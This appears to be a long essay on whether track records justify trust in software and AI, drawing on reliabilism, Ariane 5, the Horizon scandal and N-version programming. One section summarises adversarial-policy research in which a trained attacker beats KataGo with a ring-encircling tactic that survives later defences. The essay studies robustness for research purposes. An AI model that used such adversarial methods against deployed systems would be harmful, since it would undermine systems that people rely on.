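Wild errors are evidence about how a system works, so they cast doubt even on outputs that seemed correct. An understandable error that does terrible harm may tell users little new about the system, and its consequences belong in the calculation of expected harm. Humphreys seems to have had wild errors at least partly in mind, because he said that serious errors undermine the belief that an agent "truly knows what they are talking about". But he did not explain how to tell a serious error from an ordinary one. Durán assumes that the relevant experts can recognise a serious error, and says that it need not involve moral harm.

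### Durán's rerun test

Durán agrees that Humphreys has found a real problem for reliabilism, but denies that every grave error shows a system to be unreliable. He separates random errors from systematic ones, and compares a random error to a wrong guess by a student who understands the subject. He calls such an error "epistemic bad luck" and argues that people can go on trusting a system that makes one.

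To find out whether a grave error was bad luck, Durán would run the program at least twice under similar conditions. If independent runs produce the same error, it is almost certainly systematic, because bad luck that affects one run in a million has only a one-in-a-million chance of affecting the next run as well.

A rerun without the error is much weaker evidence. Some faults cause a failure only one time in ten even when their trigger is present, so a single rerun has a 90 percent chance of going well. A tester would need 29 good reruns to rule out such a fault with 95 percent confidence. The rerun also has to include the trigger, so rerunning a program on 1 March won't reveal that it can't handle 29 February.

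One of Durán's examples of a random error is a race condition, in which a program's result depends on which of its parts finishes first. The timing may be unpredictable, but the defect is in the code and causes the same error whenever the same timing occurs. Engineers would call that a systematic failure and try to fix it, but they would have a reason to leave it alone if they treated it as bad luck.

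Bad luck also does not make an error less harmful. Even if pump B's overdoses were completely random, its expected harm would still be 10,009 units per million uses. The nurse might be justified in believing the display, but the hospital would be wrong to choose pump B over pump A.

### When the evidence for reliability is at fault

Durán finds systematic errors harder to excuse because they will happen again. He argues that a grave systematic error occurs because a reliability indicator, a piece of evidence that supports trust in the system, is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and he proposes a condition for each case. In his recent work, these indicators fall into three groups: technical performance, the scientific concepts and theories built into the system, and its acceptance by experts and the public.

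An *inadequate* indicator supports the system only in some circumstances. For example, a face recognition program may be reliable until people start wearing masks in a pandemic. Durán says an indicator counts in a new setting only if the methods and standards behind it are reliable there too. Otherwise, people should suspend their trust until the masks come off or the developers find a method that works on covered faces. They need not give up on the program for good, just as someone who can't recognise a barn in fog has no reason to distrust their eyes on a clear day.

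An *incorrect* indicator is the wrong kind of evidence for the claim. The high score of Wu and Zhang's network, for example, was the wrong kind of evidence for its judgements about criminals. Durán's "anti-defeat clause" allows people to keep using an indicator unless a better one is available that would make them stop believing the output. In this example, the better indicator would exclude facial features and use social, economic and psychological theories of crime. Anyone with access to it would have to switch. The new indicator might lead to new errors, so Durán adds that there must be no better indicator that defeats it in turn.

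Goldman had included a similar clause in his 1979 theory. The philosopher Laurence BonJour later imagined a woman with reliable clairvoyant powers who has good reason to think that clairvoyance does not exist. She uses her powers and comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Under Goldman's clause, her belief is not justified if she had another reliable process available, such as considering the scientific evidence, that would have led her not to hold it.

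Durán's example of a *missing* indicator is NarxCare, an American system that wrongly flagged a patient, Kathryn, as a drug abuser. Her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, which nobody had considered when assessing the system. Because people can't design a test for a problem they haven't thought of, Durán relies on debate among experts and others, who may override an earlier judgement about the system. A doctor who had checked Kathryn's medical history could have caught the mistake. Checking every output would defeat the system's purpose, so he recommends checking only critical outputs.

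This is good advice for protecting patients but a weaker defence of NarxCare's reliability. If a doctor has to catch the system's worst errors, the evidence supports trusting the doctor and the system together, not the system alone.

### Testing the reply on Ariane 5

Durán uses the loss of Ariane 5 as an example of a statistically insignificant but serious error. A reviewer of his article objected that nobody can repeat a launch, and that it would seem wrong to dismiss such a loss just because the error was random. Durán answers that Ariane 5 is better understood as involving an incorrect indicator, so the anti-defeat clause applies. The better indicator would have required an inertial reference system that could handle 64-bit numbers.

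He could have used his rerun test more fully. The backup unit failed in the same way in flight, and the investigators later ran the unit's software again. Both served as reruns, and both point to a systematic error. But the investigators needed the flight data to rerun the software, and by the time they had it, the rocket had been destroyed.

The anti-defeat clause is harder to apply. The project trusted the unit largely because it had worked on Ariane 4. One could call that indicator inadequate, because it applied only to Ariane 4's trajectory, or say that an indicator was missing, because nobody had tested the unit on the new trajectory. Durán calls the indicator incorrect. These labels lead to different remedies, and someone who knew only that the rocket had broken up could not choose between them. Naming the indicator that Durán proposes would require knowing that the failure came from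 converting a 64-bit number.

Durán also does not say whether a better indicator is "available" whenever people could have gathered the evidence or only when they already have it. The engineers knew the planned trajectory and could have tested the unit on it, so if evidence they could have gathered counts, they were not justified in trusting the unit. But somebody can nearly always run another test, so by that standard hardly anyone would be justified in trusting anything. If only evidence they already had counts, their trust may have been justified until the unit shut down, and the clause would not have helped them.

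His reply therefore depends on knowing where an error came from. He more or less accepts this, since he says that the best strategy is to trace the error to the indicator that failed. Sometimes that takes no knowledge of the system's inner workings. Border guards, for example, can notice that the misidentified travellers were all wearing masks. But somebody had to read the code to trace the Ariane 5 error.

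### What one grave error should change

Durán ends by warning that withdrawing trust after any single grave error may do more harm than good. He thinks Humphreys expects more than any theory of knowledge can provide, because errors are inevitable and some will be grave.

Withdrawing a system after its first grave error can lead to more grave errors. Suppose a system makes one grave error per million cases on average, and the people it replaced made ten. If it handles a million cases a year, it has a 63 percent chance of making at least one grave error within a year. Withdrawing it then would return the work to people who make grave errors ten times as often.

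Durán's own example is less convincing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an AI system called BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment. The drug was effective, but it made patients more vulnerable to other viruses, such as herpes, which can be particularly harmful to people with weak immune systems. Durán does not think this makes BenevolentAI unreliable, and he is probably right. But doctors knew about these side effects and could avoid giving the drug to patients at high risk. Humphreys's objection is more troubling when nobody can tell who is at risk.

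How much people should change their minds after a grave error depends on what they believed before it. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 90 percent chance that pump B causes an overdose in one in a billion uses, and a 10 percent chance that it causes one in a million. One overdose then occurs in the first 100,000 uses. The chance of this was about one in 10,000 at the lower rate and one in 11 at the higher rate. By Bayes's rule, the hospital should now be 99 percent sure of the higher rate.

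The same overdose is statistically significant for the overdose rate but not for the overall failure rate. If the pump had already failed once in those 100,000 uses, it has now failed twice, which is well within the normal variation for a pump that averages ten failures per million uses.

Reliabilists could therefore answer Humphreys more simply than Durán does, by keeping separate rates for grave and minor errors. One grave error can then overturn a claim that such errors almost never happen. It should change little if people already expected grave errors at about that rate. For example, a hospital that believes the overdose rate is one in a million should barely revise that belief if it sees its first overdose after a million uses. But this answer helps only once a grave error has happened. After n uses without one, the record provides only a weak upper limit of 3/n on the rate of grave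 errors.

### What is at stake and who is relying on the system

In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue that in some high-stakes uses of machine learning, people also need a moral justification, which reliabilism does not provide. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) try to include the moral stakes in computational reliabilism. They point out that the theory lacks an adequate account of how often a process must be right to count as reliable. The minimum is being right more often than wrong, and they argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes.

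They use a well-known example about a bank. You want to deposit a cheque on a Friday, but the queues are long. You remember that the bank opens on Saturdays, so you plan to come back the next day. If a late deposit would cost you only a small fine, most people would say that you know the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, they may say that you don't know until you have checked the opening hours, though your evidence is the same. Philosophers call this effect of practical stakes on knowledge *pragmatic encroachment*.

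The logic of expected harm gives a similar result. Suppose that acting on a correct output brings a benefit G, acting on a wrong one does harm H, and e is the chance that the output is wrong. Acting on it does more good than harm on average if (1 − e)G is greater than eH, which means that

e < G / (G + H)

If a wrong output does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system can be wrong up to 10 percent of the time before the total harm exceeds the total benefit. If a wrong output does 9,999 times as much harm, the system can be wrong only once in 10,000 times.

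Philosophers who reject pragmatic encroachment could say that you know the bank will be open in both cases, and that the higher stakes only give you more reason to check. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides would recommend checking when a mistake would be disastrous.

But a higher threshold does not fully answer Humphreys. Pumps A and B have the same overall failure rate, so any threshold for that rate will accept both or reject both. Schmidt and Blatt partly address this, because they would consider separate limits for false positives and false negatives, and for different social groups. A hospital could likewise set one limit for delays and a much stricter one for overdoses, though showing that a pump meets a stricter limit requires a longer record.

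Schmidt and Blatt also argue that reliability depends on who is using the system, because the process that produces a belief includes the user's interpretation of the computer's output. They worked with KIARA, a German research project that develops robots to help emergency services investigate dangers such as dirty bombs. When the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a beginner may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious.

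The robot's radiation map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory the radiation may come from something that isn't solid. Gamma rays can also hide alpha or beta rays, which the map does not show. A police officer who knows this will not treat a clear map as proof that a room is safe, but an untrained officer might walk in. If the robot's good record came from trained operators, that record is weak evidence of what will happen when untrained officers use the robot.

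Most users cannot discover such limits for themselves. Schmidt and Blatt therefore propose that independent certifiers assess both the system and the training of its users. The certifiers would need a "construction model" that describes the system's main parts, how they work together, what problems the developers expect and what the developers have done about them. Here Schmidt and Blatt follow the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, who argues that people need to know something about a system's inner workings to understand what errors it might make.

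## Why a system fails, and what knowing the cause adds

Two methods can have similar records for different reasons, and those reasons affect how well each method will work in future. In *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, the philosopher Jonathan Adler (2005) imagines a factory where exactly one widget in every thousand has a serious defect. One inspector, Smith, plays a video game and stamps every widget "OK" without looking, so he is right exactly 999 times in 1,000. The other, Jones, tests each widget carefully with a detector, but small slips and interference that nobody has managed to trace give her an average of three errors in 1,000. Smith has the better record, and he offers his manager an even bet that he is right whenever he and Jones disagree.

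Jones has the same error rate for good widgets and defective ones, so the results over a million widgets are easy to work out.

| Per million widgets | Smith | Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 999,000 | 997,000 |
| Good widgets rejected | 0 | 2,997 |
| Defective widgets passed | 1,000 | 3 |

Smith would win his bet about three times in four, because most of the widgets that Jones rejects are good. But Smith lets through over 300 times as many defective widgets as Jones does.

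Adler argues that Jones can know that a widget is sound and Smith can't, even though Smith is right more often. If a widget were defective, Smith would still call it OK, but Jones almost certainly wouldn't. Adler takes this as an objection to most versions of reliabilism.

A reliabilist could reply that the inspectors, like the infusion pumps, need separate rates. Smith catches none of the defects and Jones catches 99.7 percent. That reply is fair if there are enough defective widgets to count. But knowing how each inspector works also lets the manager predict results that nobody has counted yet. If a worn machine raises the defect rate to one in ten, Smith's accuracy will drop to 90 percent and Jones's will stay at 99.7 percent, because only her verdicts depend on the widgets.

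### Program, method or environment

Durán's classification of the Ariane 5 accident drew on remarks by Judea Pearl. In *The Limitations of Opaque Learning Machines*, Pearl (2019) complains that when an opaque system goes wrong, its users don't know whether the program, the method, or a change in the environment is at fault. Each cause leads to different predictions.

Suppose a hospital uses a program to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. It normally misses 20 cases in 1,000, but last month it missed about 60. In each of the following explanations, the program misses four out of five cases in a group that makes up 5 percent of the total.

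The fault may be in the program. For example, an update may have reversed the brightness of images from one of the hospital's 20 scanners. The program would then keep missing cases from that scanner while doing as well as ever on the other 19. Engineers could correct the code, rerun the images of the missed cases and expect the program to find nearly all of those cases.

A system may also fail because its method is unsuitable. Staff use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move, and these scanners print a label in the corner of the image. During training, the program learned to treat the label as a sign of pneumonia, so it now misses pneumonia in patients whose images have no label. The developers have to retrain the program, rather than correct a line of code, and test it on images where the label doesn't predict the disease. Many of the program's earlier successes also came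 from the label, so they are weaker evidence of its reliability than they seemed.

Or the environment may have changed, because a new virus causes a pneumonia that looks different on an X-ray. The program still works on the older kinds of pneumonia. Training it on the new cases should help until another new virus appears.

| Cause | Misses per 1,000 last month | What the cause predicts |
|---|---|---|
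| Program | About 60 | About 60 until the repair, then about 20 |
| Method | About 60 | About 800 at a hospital whose scanners print no label |
| Environment | About 60 | About 410 if the virus comes to cause half of all cases |

The hospital's error count is the same in every row, though one cause calls for a morning's work and another for withdrawing the program.

In real cases the categories overlap, because a change in the environment often exposes a method that was unsuitable all along. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, discuss a program that learned to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as loss of smell. As the virus mutated, those symptoms became less common. Anyone who knew that the program relied on them could have predicted that it would get worse, but its users might not have known what it relied on.

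Relying on a pattern can also change the environment that produced it. *Gears vs Behavior* gives the example of the Phillips curve, a historical pattern in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. It seemed that a government could therefore keep unemployment low by keeping inflation high. When central banks allowed more inflation, people came to expect it and changed their behaviour, and in the 1970s several countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time. The economist Robert Lucas argued that economists could not use past data to predict the effects of a new policy unless they understood the behaviour behind the data.

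### Equal scores with different causes

Pigeons provide a clear example of similar scores with different causes. *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers* (Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments in which pigeons earned food by pecking the correct one of two buttons when they saw an image of breast tissue. In 15 days, the birds learned to tell cancer from healthy tissue on microscope slides with about 85 percent accuracy. Four other birds had the much harder task of deciding whether lumps on mammograms were cancerous, and after 80 days two of them had reached about 80 percent.

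The researchers then showed the birds new images. On the slides, the birds scored 85 percent on new images and 87 percent on familiar ones. On the lumps, they averaged 71 percent on familiar images and 50 percent on new ones, which is no better than guessing. Even the two best birds had only memorised the pictures.

The researchers discovered this without looking inside a pigeon's brain. By changing one feature at a time, they also learned something about how the birds recognised cancer. When they removed differences in colour and brightness, the birds did worse on new slides than before but still better than chance, so those differences explained part of their success. Experiments like these can reveal a good deal about the cause of a result, but only if somebody thinks of the right feature to change.

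Neural networks can take similar shortcuts. HealthExec describes a 2021 University of Washington study of programs that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Su-In Lee and colleagues trained networks on images like those in earlier studies, whose networks had seemed very accurate. The new networks did well on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. The networks had relied partly on features outside the lungs, such as text markers that differed between hospitals.

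An AI tool can pass a test on outside images and still fail in practice. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports that a tool for grading knee arthritis had an error rate of 13 percent in such a test, within the 10 to 14 percent range for people doing a similar task in research conditions. The tool nevertheless failed when a hospital started using it.

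Training can even produce different solutions from the same data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. Their accuracy on ordinary test images was nearly identical, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated images, the standard deviation was about 2.4 points. Similarly, copies of a network for detecting eye disease that were equally good on familiar types of camera differed much more on a type that was missing from the training data.

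D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*, because the data and the test score do not determine which of many possible solutions the training will produce. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others a day at first and recovers after D days on average. Early in the epidemic, the number of infected people grows in proportion to

e^((β − 1/D)t)

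Only the difference between β and 1/D affects this growth. Suppose one model has β = 0.3 and D = 10, and another has β = 0.4 and D = 5. The difference is 0.2 in both, so both models predict that infections will grow by 22 percent a day. Weeks more of early data would make both models look better without helping anyone choose between them. But the first predicts that 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second only 15 percent. A doctor could quickly find out which model is right by measuring how long patients stay infectious.

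### A superhuman record at Go

KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs can beat it.

The attacking program usually lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo plays as though the ring is safe until it is too late to save it. Strong players rarely play like this, so KataGo's record against them provided little evidence of the problem. Once the researchers understood the method, one of them, a strong amateur, learned to use it to beat top Go programs without a computer's help. Knowing which positions caused the failure had let the researchers predict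 that it would also occur in programs other than KataGo.

Knowing the cause of the failure did not give researchers a way to repair the system. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), then trained new adversaries against each one.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 81% |
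| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the attacks the researchers already knew about, so anyone who tested only those attacks would have concluded that these defences had worked. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. The researchers could describe the positions in which the programs failed, but they could not identify the faulty calculation in the network and correct it.

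None of the defences tested in 2024 solved the problem. A later version of KataGo may be more robust, but its developers could show that only by testing it with adversaries trained against that version. The weakness hardly matters to someone who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games, but a similar one would matter a great deal in a system that criminals had a reason to attack.

### Would you trust a pigeon?

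In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would soon do better. Ramón Alvarado, the philosopher whom Schmidt and Blatt follow, replied in *Should we replace radiologists with deep learning?* (2022). He argues that even if a pigeon were cheaper than a radiologist, more accurate and better at prediction, this would not be a good enough reason to trust it as people trust a radiologist. The same qualities are therefore not a good enough reason to trust a network in that way. He also argues that nobody has properly established how reliable these networks are, so the claims in their favour may not be true.

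The real pigeons were less capable than the argument requires. University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*, an article about Alvarado's work, begins by claiming that pigeons quickly learn to detect cancerous masses on X-rays, but Levenson's birds failed at judging masses. Pigeons may be better at reading other scans. Popular Science's *Pigeons are surprisingly good at detecting cancer* describes a newer study in which six birds learned to indicate whether short CT videos showed a growth in the lung.

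We may be reluctant to trust a pigeon partly because it can't answer a patient's questions or take responsibility for a mistake, however rarely it makes one. People do rely on animals whose methods they don't understand. Customs officers use sniffer dogs, for example, although they normally follow an alert with a search, which shows whether the dog was right. A pigeon would be in a similar position if its pecks led a radiologist to look at a scan again. Alvarado's argument is therefore strong against replacing radiologists, but much weaker against giving them an accurate but unexplained second opinion.

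### Not knowing where the errors are

*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) raises three objections to the theory, one of which concerns what Alvarado calls "error-related opacity". The theory mainly addresses people's inability to follow all the steps in a calculation, which is a different problem from not knowing about its errors. A driver may know that brakes overheat on long descents without knowing how they work. The engineers behind the Warsaw braking rule could read every line of it but still overlooked the one-wheeled landing. Symons and Alvarado had already complained in *Can we trust Big Data?* that philosophers of computing neglected how people detect and manage errors.

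A defender of computational reliabilism can argue that people may learn about a system's errors from outside it. Levenson and colleagues did this with their pigeons. The healthy slide the birds found hardest was densely packed with cells, as cancer often is, and one cancerous slide they often got wrong had unusually few. But the researchers needed both a pathologist's knowledge and the mistakes themselves to notice the pattern. They could not have examined errors too rare to have occurred yet.

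Even for ordinary software, engineers know more about how many errors there are than about what the errors will do. In *Understanding Error Rates in Software Engineering*, Horner and Symons (2019) examined about 100 papers published since 1970, found eleven that covered enough projects and types of error to be useful, and added their own analysis of the Linux operating system. Average error rates ranged from 0.5 to 3 per hundred lines of code and had stayed roughly constant for 40 years. At the typical rate of one or two per hundred lines, a million-line program would contain 10,000 to 20,000 errors.

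They sorted the errors into four types: misunderstandings of the specification, and mistakes in logic, numerical calculation and memory use. The studies reported misunderstandings of the specification most often. The conversion error on Ariane 5 would be a numerical mistake, but the same error had been harmless on Ariane 4, so one cannot tell from its type alone how serious it was. Horner and Symons therefore distinguish an error's type from its consequences in a particular use. They hold that reliability depends largely on those consequences and on how the errors are distributed.

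Linux shows how little an error count reveals about reliability. By one count, it has two errors per hundred lines outside its core, about the same as other software, yet roughly 10 billion devices use it or were developed with it. The count may be too high, because the tool that produced it flags suspicious code whether or not that code ever causes a failure. Even so, Adams's figures for IBM showed that a program can contain many faults that rarely lead to failure.

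Horner and Symons leave open whether a more detailed list of causes would help engineers prevent errors. They suggest, but did not run, an experiment in which two groups of students build the same software. One group would record every misunderstanding of the specification under a single heading, and the other would separate them by cause.

### Testing AI as doctors test drugs

Medicine offers the best case for relying on results without knowing their cause, and the philosopher Alex John London makes it in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. It would have been cruel to withhold these drugs until somebody could explain how they worked.

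Ratti and Zuchowski set out the argument as an analogy with medicine. Researchers often know that a drug is linked to an outcome but have little theory to explain the link and don't know the mechanism, and machine learning is similar. Medicine relies on randomised trials in such cases, so perhaps AI can too. In one trial of this kind, researchers randomly assigned 80,033 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists or by one radiologist with an AI system. Early results showed similar rates of cancer detection in the two groups and much less work for the radiologists who had the AI.

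Explanations have also misled doctors. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign that a patient may die suddenly, so drugs that suppress them seemed certain to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, tested two such drugs. Of the 755 patients who took them, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. Doctors who trusted the explanation over the trial would have kept prescribing drugs that raised the risk of death.

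London's argument is a strong one for testing, but a randomised trial provides more than a track record. Apart from chance differences, random assignment makes the two groups similar in everything but the treatment. If one group does better by more than chance would explain, the treatment must be the reason. A record of patients who happened to take a drug doesn't allow that conclusion, because they may have been healthier to begin with. The argument therefore supports well-designed comparisons, which most systems with a good record have never had.

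The analogy between drugs and AI is also imperfect. Ratti and Zuchowski point out that the usefulness of trials does not follow from a lack of theory or mechanism. Doctors learned from experience that trials work for drugs without them. That is a reason to try trials on AI, but it can't guarantee that they will work as well.

One reason for doubt is that a drug stays the same after its trial, while developers update software. Another is that human bodies are much alike from one hospital to the next, while scanners and record-keeping can differ a lot. Software can also respond to irrelevant details, such as the label in the corner of an X-ray, which a drug can't do. Finally, people can deliberately attack software. The nearest medical equivalent is bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics, and doctors don't rely on the original trials alone to judge whether those antibiotics still work.

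Drug trials are no better than other track records at revealing rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the rate of that reaction could still be one in 1,000 by the 3/n formula. Doctors and regulators accept this risk partly because untreated illness also does harm, and regulators keep monitoring side effects after they approve a drug. There is less to gain from taking such a risk to automate a job that people already do safely.

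London's example of lithium also supports the other side. Doctors do not fully know why lithium works, but they know a lot about how it does harm. The kidneys remove it from the body, and an effective dose is close to a poisonous one. Kidney disease, dehydration and some common painkillers can raise its level in the blood, so doctors know which patients are at risk and use regular blood tests to catch a dangerous level early. In Alvarado's terms, many of lithium's errors are not opaque, even though its benefits are. A hospital that bought an AI system based on a trial alone would usually know much less about how it could go wrong.

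### Explanations can be wrong too

Developers often try to explain an image-reading network with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that seem to have affected the output most. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* describes how researchers at Stanford and New York University tested seven ways to make these maps, each on three types of network that read chest X-rays. All seven were worse than radiologists at marking where the disease was. But a map that highlights the wrong area is hard to interpret, because either the map is wrong or the network did rely on that area.

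The University of Oregon article mentions a famous program that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow. The experiment behind it suggests that explanations can help people judge a program. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), made the program bad on purpose by training it on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of its answers, eight of them correct, to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the program at first, but only three did after seeing which parts of the photographs had affected its answers.

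Researchers can test this kind of explanation like any other claim about a cause. If the program relies on snow, it should call a husky a wolf when someone adds snow to the picture. If the answer doesn't change, the explanation is probably wrong, however convincing it looks.

### The Horizon judgment

London asks whether a treatment works for patients in general. Courts usually have to decide what happened to one person, and a good overall record may be little help with that. The British Post Office relied on such a record for its accounting system, Horizon. Fujitsu supplied the system, and branches began using it around 1999. The subpostmasters who ran the branches had to repay any shortfall that Horizon showed. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them for offences such as theft and false accounting, relying largely on Horizon's figures.

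In the case of the Post Office's Horizon software, 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, sued the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser gave judgment on the software in December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)*. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, had argued statistically that Horizon was robust. He estimated the total effect of its bugs and compared it with about three million monthly branch accounts. On his figures, bugs were very unlikely to explain more than a tiny part of any claimant's losses. Jason Coyne, the claimants' expert, searched Fujitsu's internal fault records for particular bugs. The two experts eventually agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 bugs that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts.

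The judge rejected Worden's statistical analysis, which he thought rested on unsound assumptions. He held that bugs could create false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He found that the original version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". Its replacement was somewhat better but still had a significant number of bugs. He found only the version introduced from 2017 to be far more robust.

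Even a correct figure for the rarity of bugs would not have shown that a particular subpostmaster was guilty. Suppose that bugs create a large false shortfall in one monthly account in 100,000, and that theft causes a real one equally often. Three million accounts would include about 30 shortfalls of each kind. Horizon would create no large false shortfall in 99.999 percent of accounts, yet half of the people facing a large shortfall would be innocent. The rarity of bugs matters only relative to the rarity of other explanations, and theft by subpostmasters is also rare.

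Evidence about a particular bug can help explain an individual case. In 2015 an employee at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer. The screen did not clear, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded four transfers and a shortfall of £24,000. Once Fujitsu's engineers knew the cause, they could search the records for the same pattern, and they found 112 cases at 88 branches over five years.

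## Whether failures happen together

The Dalmellington bug affected 88 branches because all of them ran the same software. When copies of a system share a fault, a single trigger can also make them all fail at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it matters most when one system is the backup for another.

### Why two channels look better than one

Suppose a reactor has two protection channels, either of which can shut it down, and each fails on one demand in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand only once in 100 million. A tester would need 300 million demands without a failure to show that directly, but only 30,000 to show that a single channel meets its own figure. So if the failures are independent, testing each channel separately could support the figure for the redundant pair with far fewer demands.

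Butler and Finelli work through a system in which three programs vote, so that it fails only if at least two of them are wrong about the same input. If each program has a chance p of failing on an input and the failures are independent, the system's chance of failing is

3p² − 2p³

If three programs each have a one in a million chance of failing on any input, and they fail independently, a system that takes their majority vote on one input a second has about a one in 93 million chance of failing within an hour. If the programs always failed on the same inputs, the vote would not help, and the chance would be about one in 280.

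Testing can't show which of these figures is closer to the truth. In another of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably include no joint failure. To rule out that rate, a tester would have to run the very long test that redundancy was supposed to avoid.

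Independence is often a reasonable assumption for physical breakdowns, because engineers can put the components in separate boxes with separate power supplies, but it is a poor assumption for two copies of a program. The backup units on Ariane 5 and at NATS stopped for the same reason as the main ones.

But copies don't always fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely coordinated machines. This setup tolerated 82 percent of software failures, because many of them depended on the exact state of one machine. The failures on Ariane 5 and at NATS, by contrast, depended on data that both units received.

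To guard against such faults, engineers can ask separate teams to write different programs from the same specification, then take a vote among the programs' outputs. This is called N-version programming, and its leading advocate was Algirdas Avižienis. Airbus used two different programs to control the slats and flaps on its A310. Swedish State Railways also used two for the signals around Gothenburg, which turn red if the programs disagree.

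### Twenty-seven programs

Advocates of the method assumed that separately written programs would fail independently, or nearly so. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption statistically in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program, from the same specification, that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. They compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which they had checked thoroughly.

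Most of the programs Knight and Leveson tested were very good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99 percent confidence, which required a test statistic above 2.33. The statistic was 100.51, so the evidence was much stronger than the 99 percent figure suggests.

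The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but comparing cosines can give the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do if it is 180 degrees. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so copying or a common teacher is unlikely to explain them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

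### The dispute

Avižienis and three of his former students objected that the programmers had worked casually, that the testing was inadequate and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. In their own experiment at UCLA, six teams removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted for use, and only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson argue in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because a vote compares outputs. In their experiment, some faults in unrelated parts of the programs caused failures on the same inputs. The published UCLA results did not include failure rates or a test of independence. The 64-page UCLA specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

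This is one side's account of a bad-tempered argument, but it contains a result that the other side would have found hard to dismiss. A NASA group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, analysed 20 programs that teams had developed by a method close to UCLA's. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The critics had a better point about what counts as a failure. Mark Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of its programs make *similar* errors, because if the errors differ, the system detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer has also failed. Otherwise, a program that always stopped without answering would count as perfectly reliable. Which view is more useful depends on whether the system can safely stop. Detecting a disagreement prevents most of the harm on a railway,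 which can turn its signals red and wait, but not on an aircraft that needs its flight controls continuously.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their authors never meet. For each input, let θ be the share of all the programs that people might write for the task that would fail on it. The average of θ over the inputs that occur in use is p, the failure rate of a typical program. Two programs chosen at random both fail on a particular input with probability θ², so their chance of failing together in use is

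average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much θ differs from one input to another. It can't be negative, so separately written programs fail together, on average, at least as often as independence predicts. They fail together more often if some inputs are harder than others, because the variance is then positive.

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, and that each of two programs fails on a hard input with probability 0.1 and never fails on any other. Each program then fails on one input in 10,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in 100 million. But both fail on a hard input with probability 0.01, so they fail together on one input in 100,000, a thousand times as often as under independence. If one program fails, the input must be hard, so the other has a 10 percent chance of failing as well.

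Testing each program separately would give the same failure rate of one in 10,000 whether or not the hard inputs existed. To tell whether the programs fail together, the tester would need track records that list which inputs each program failed on and contain enough failures to compare.

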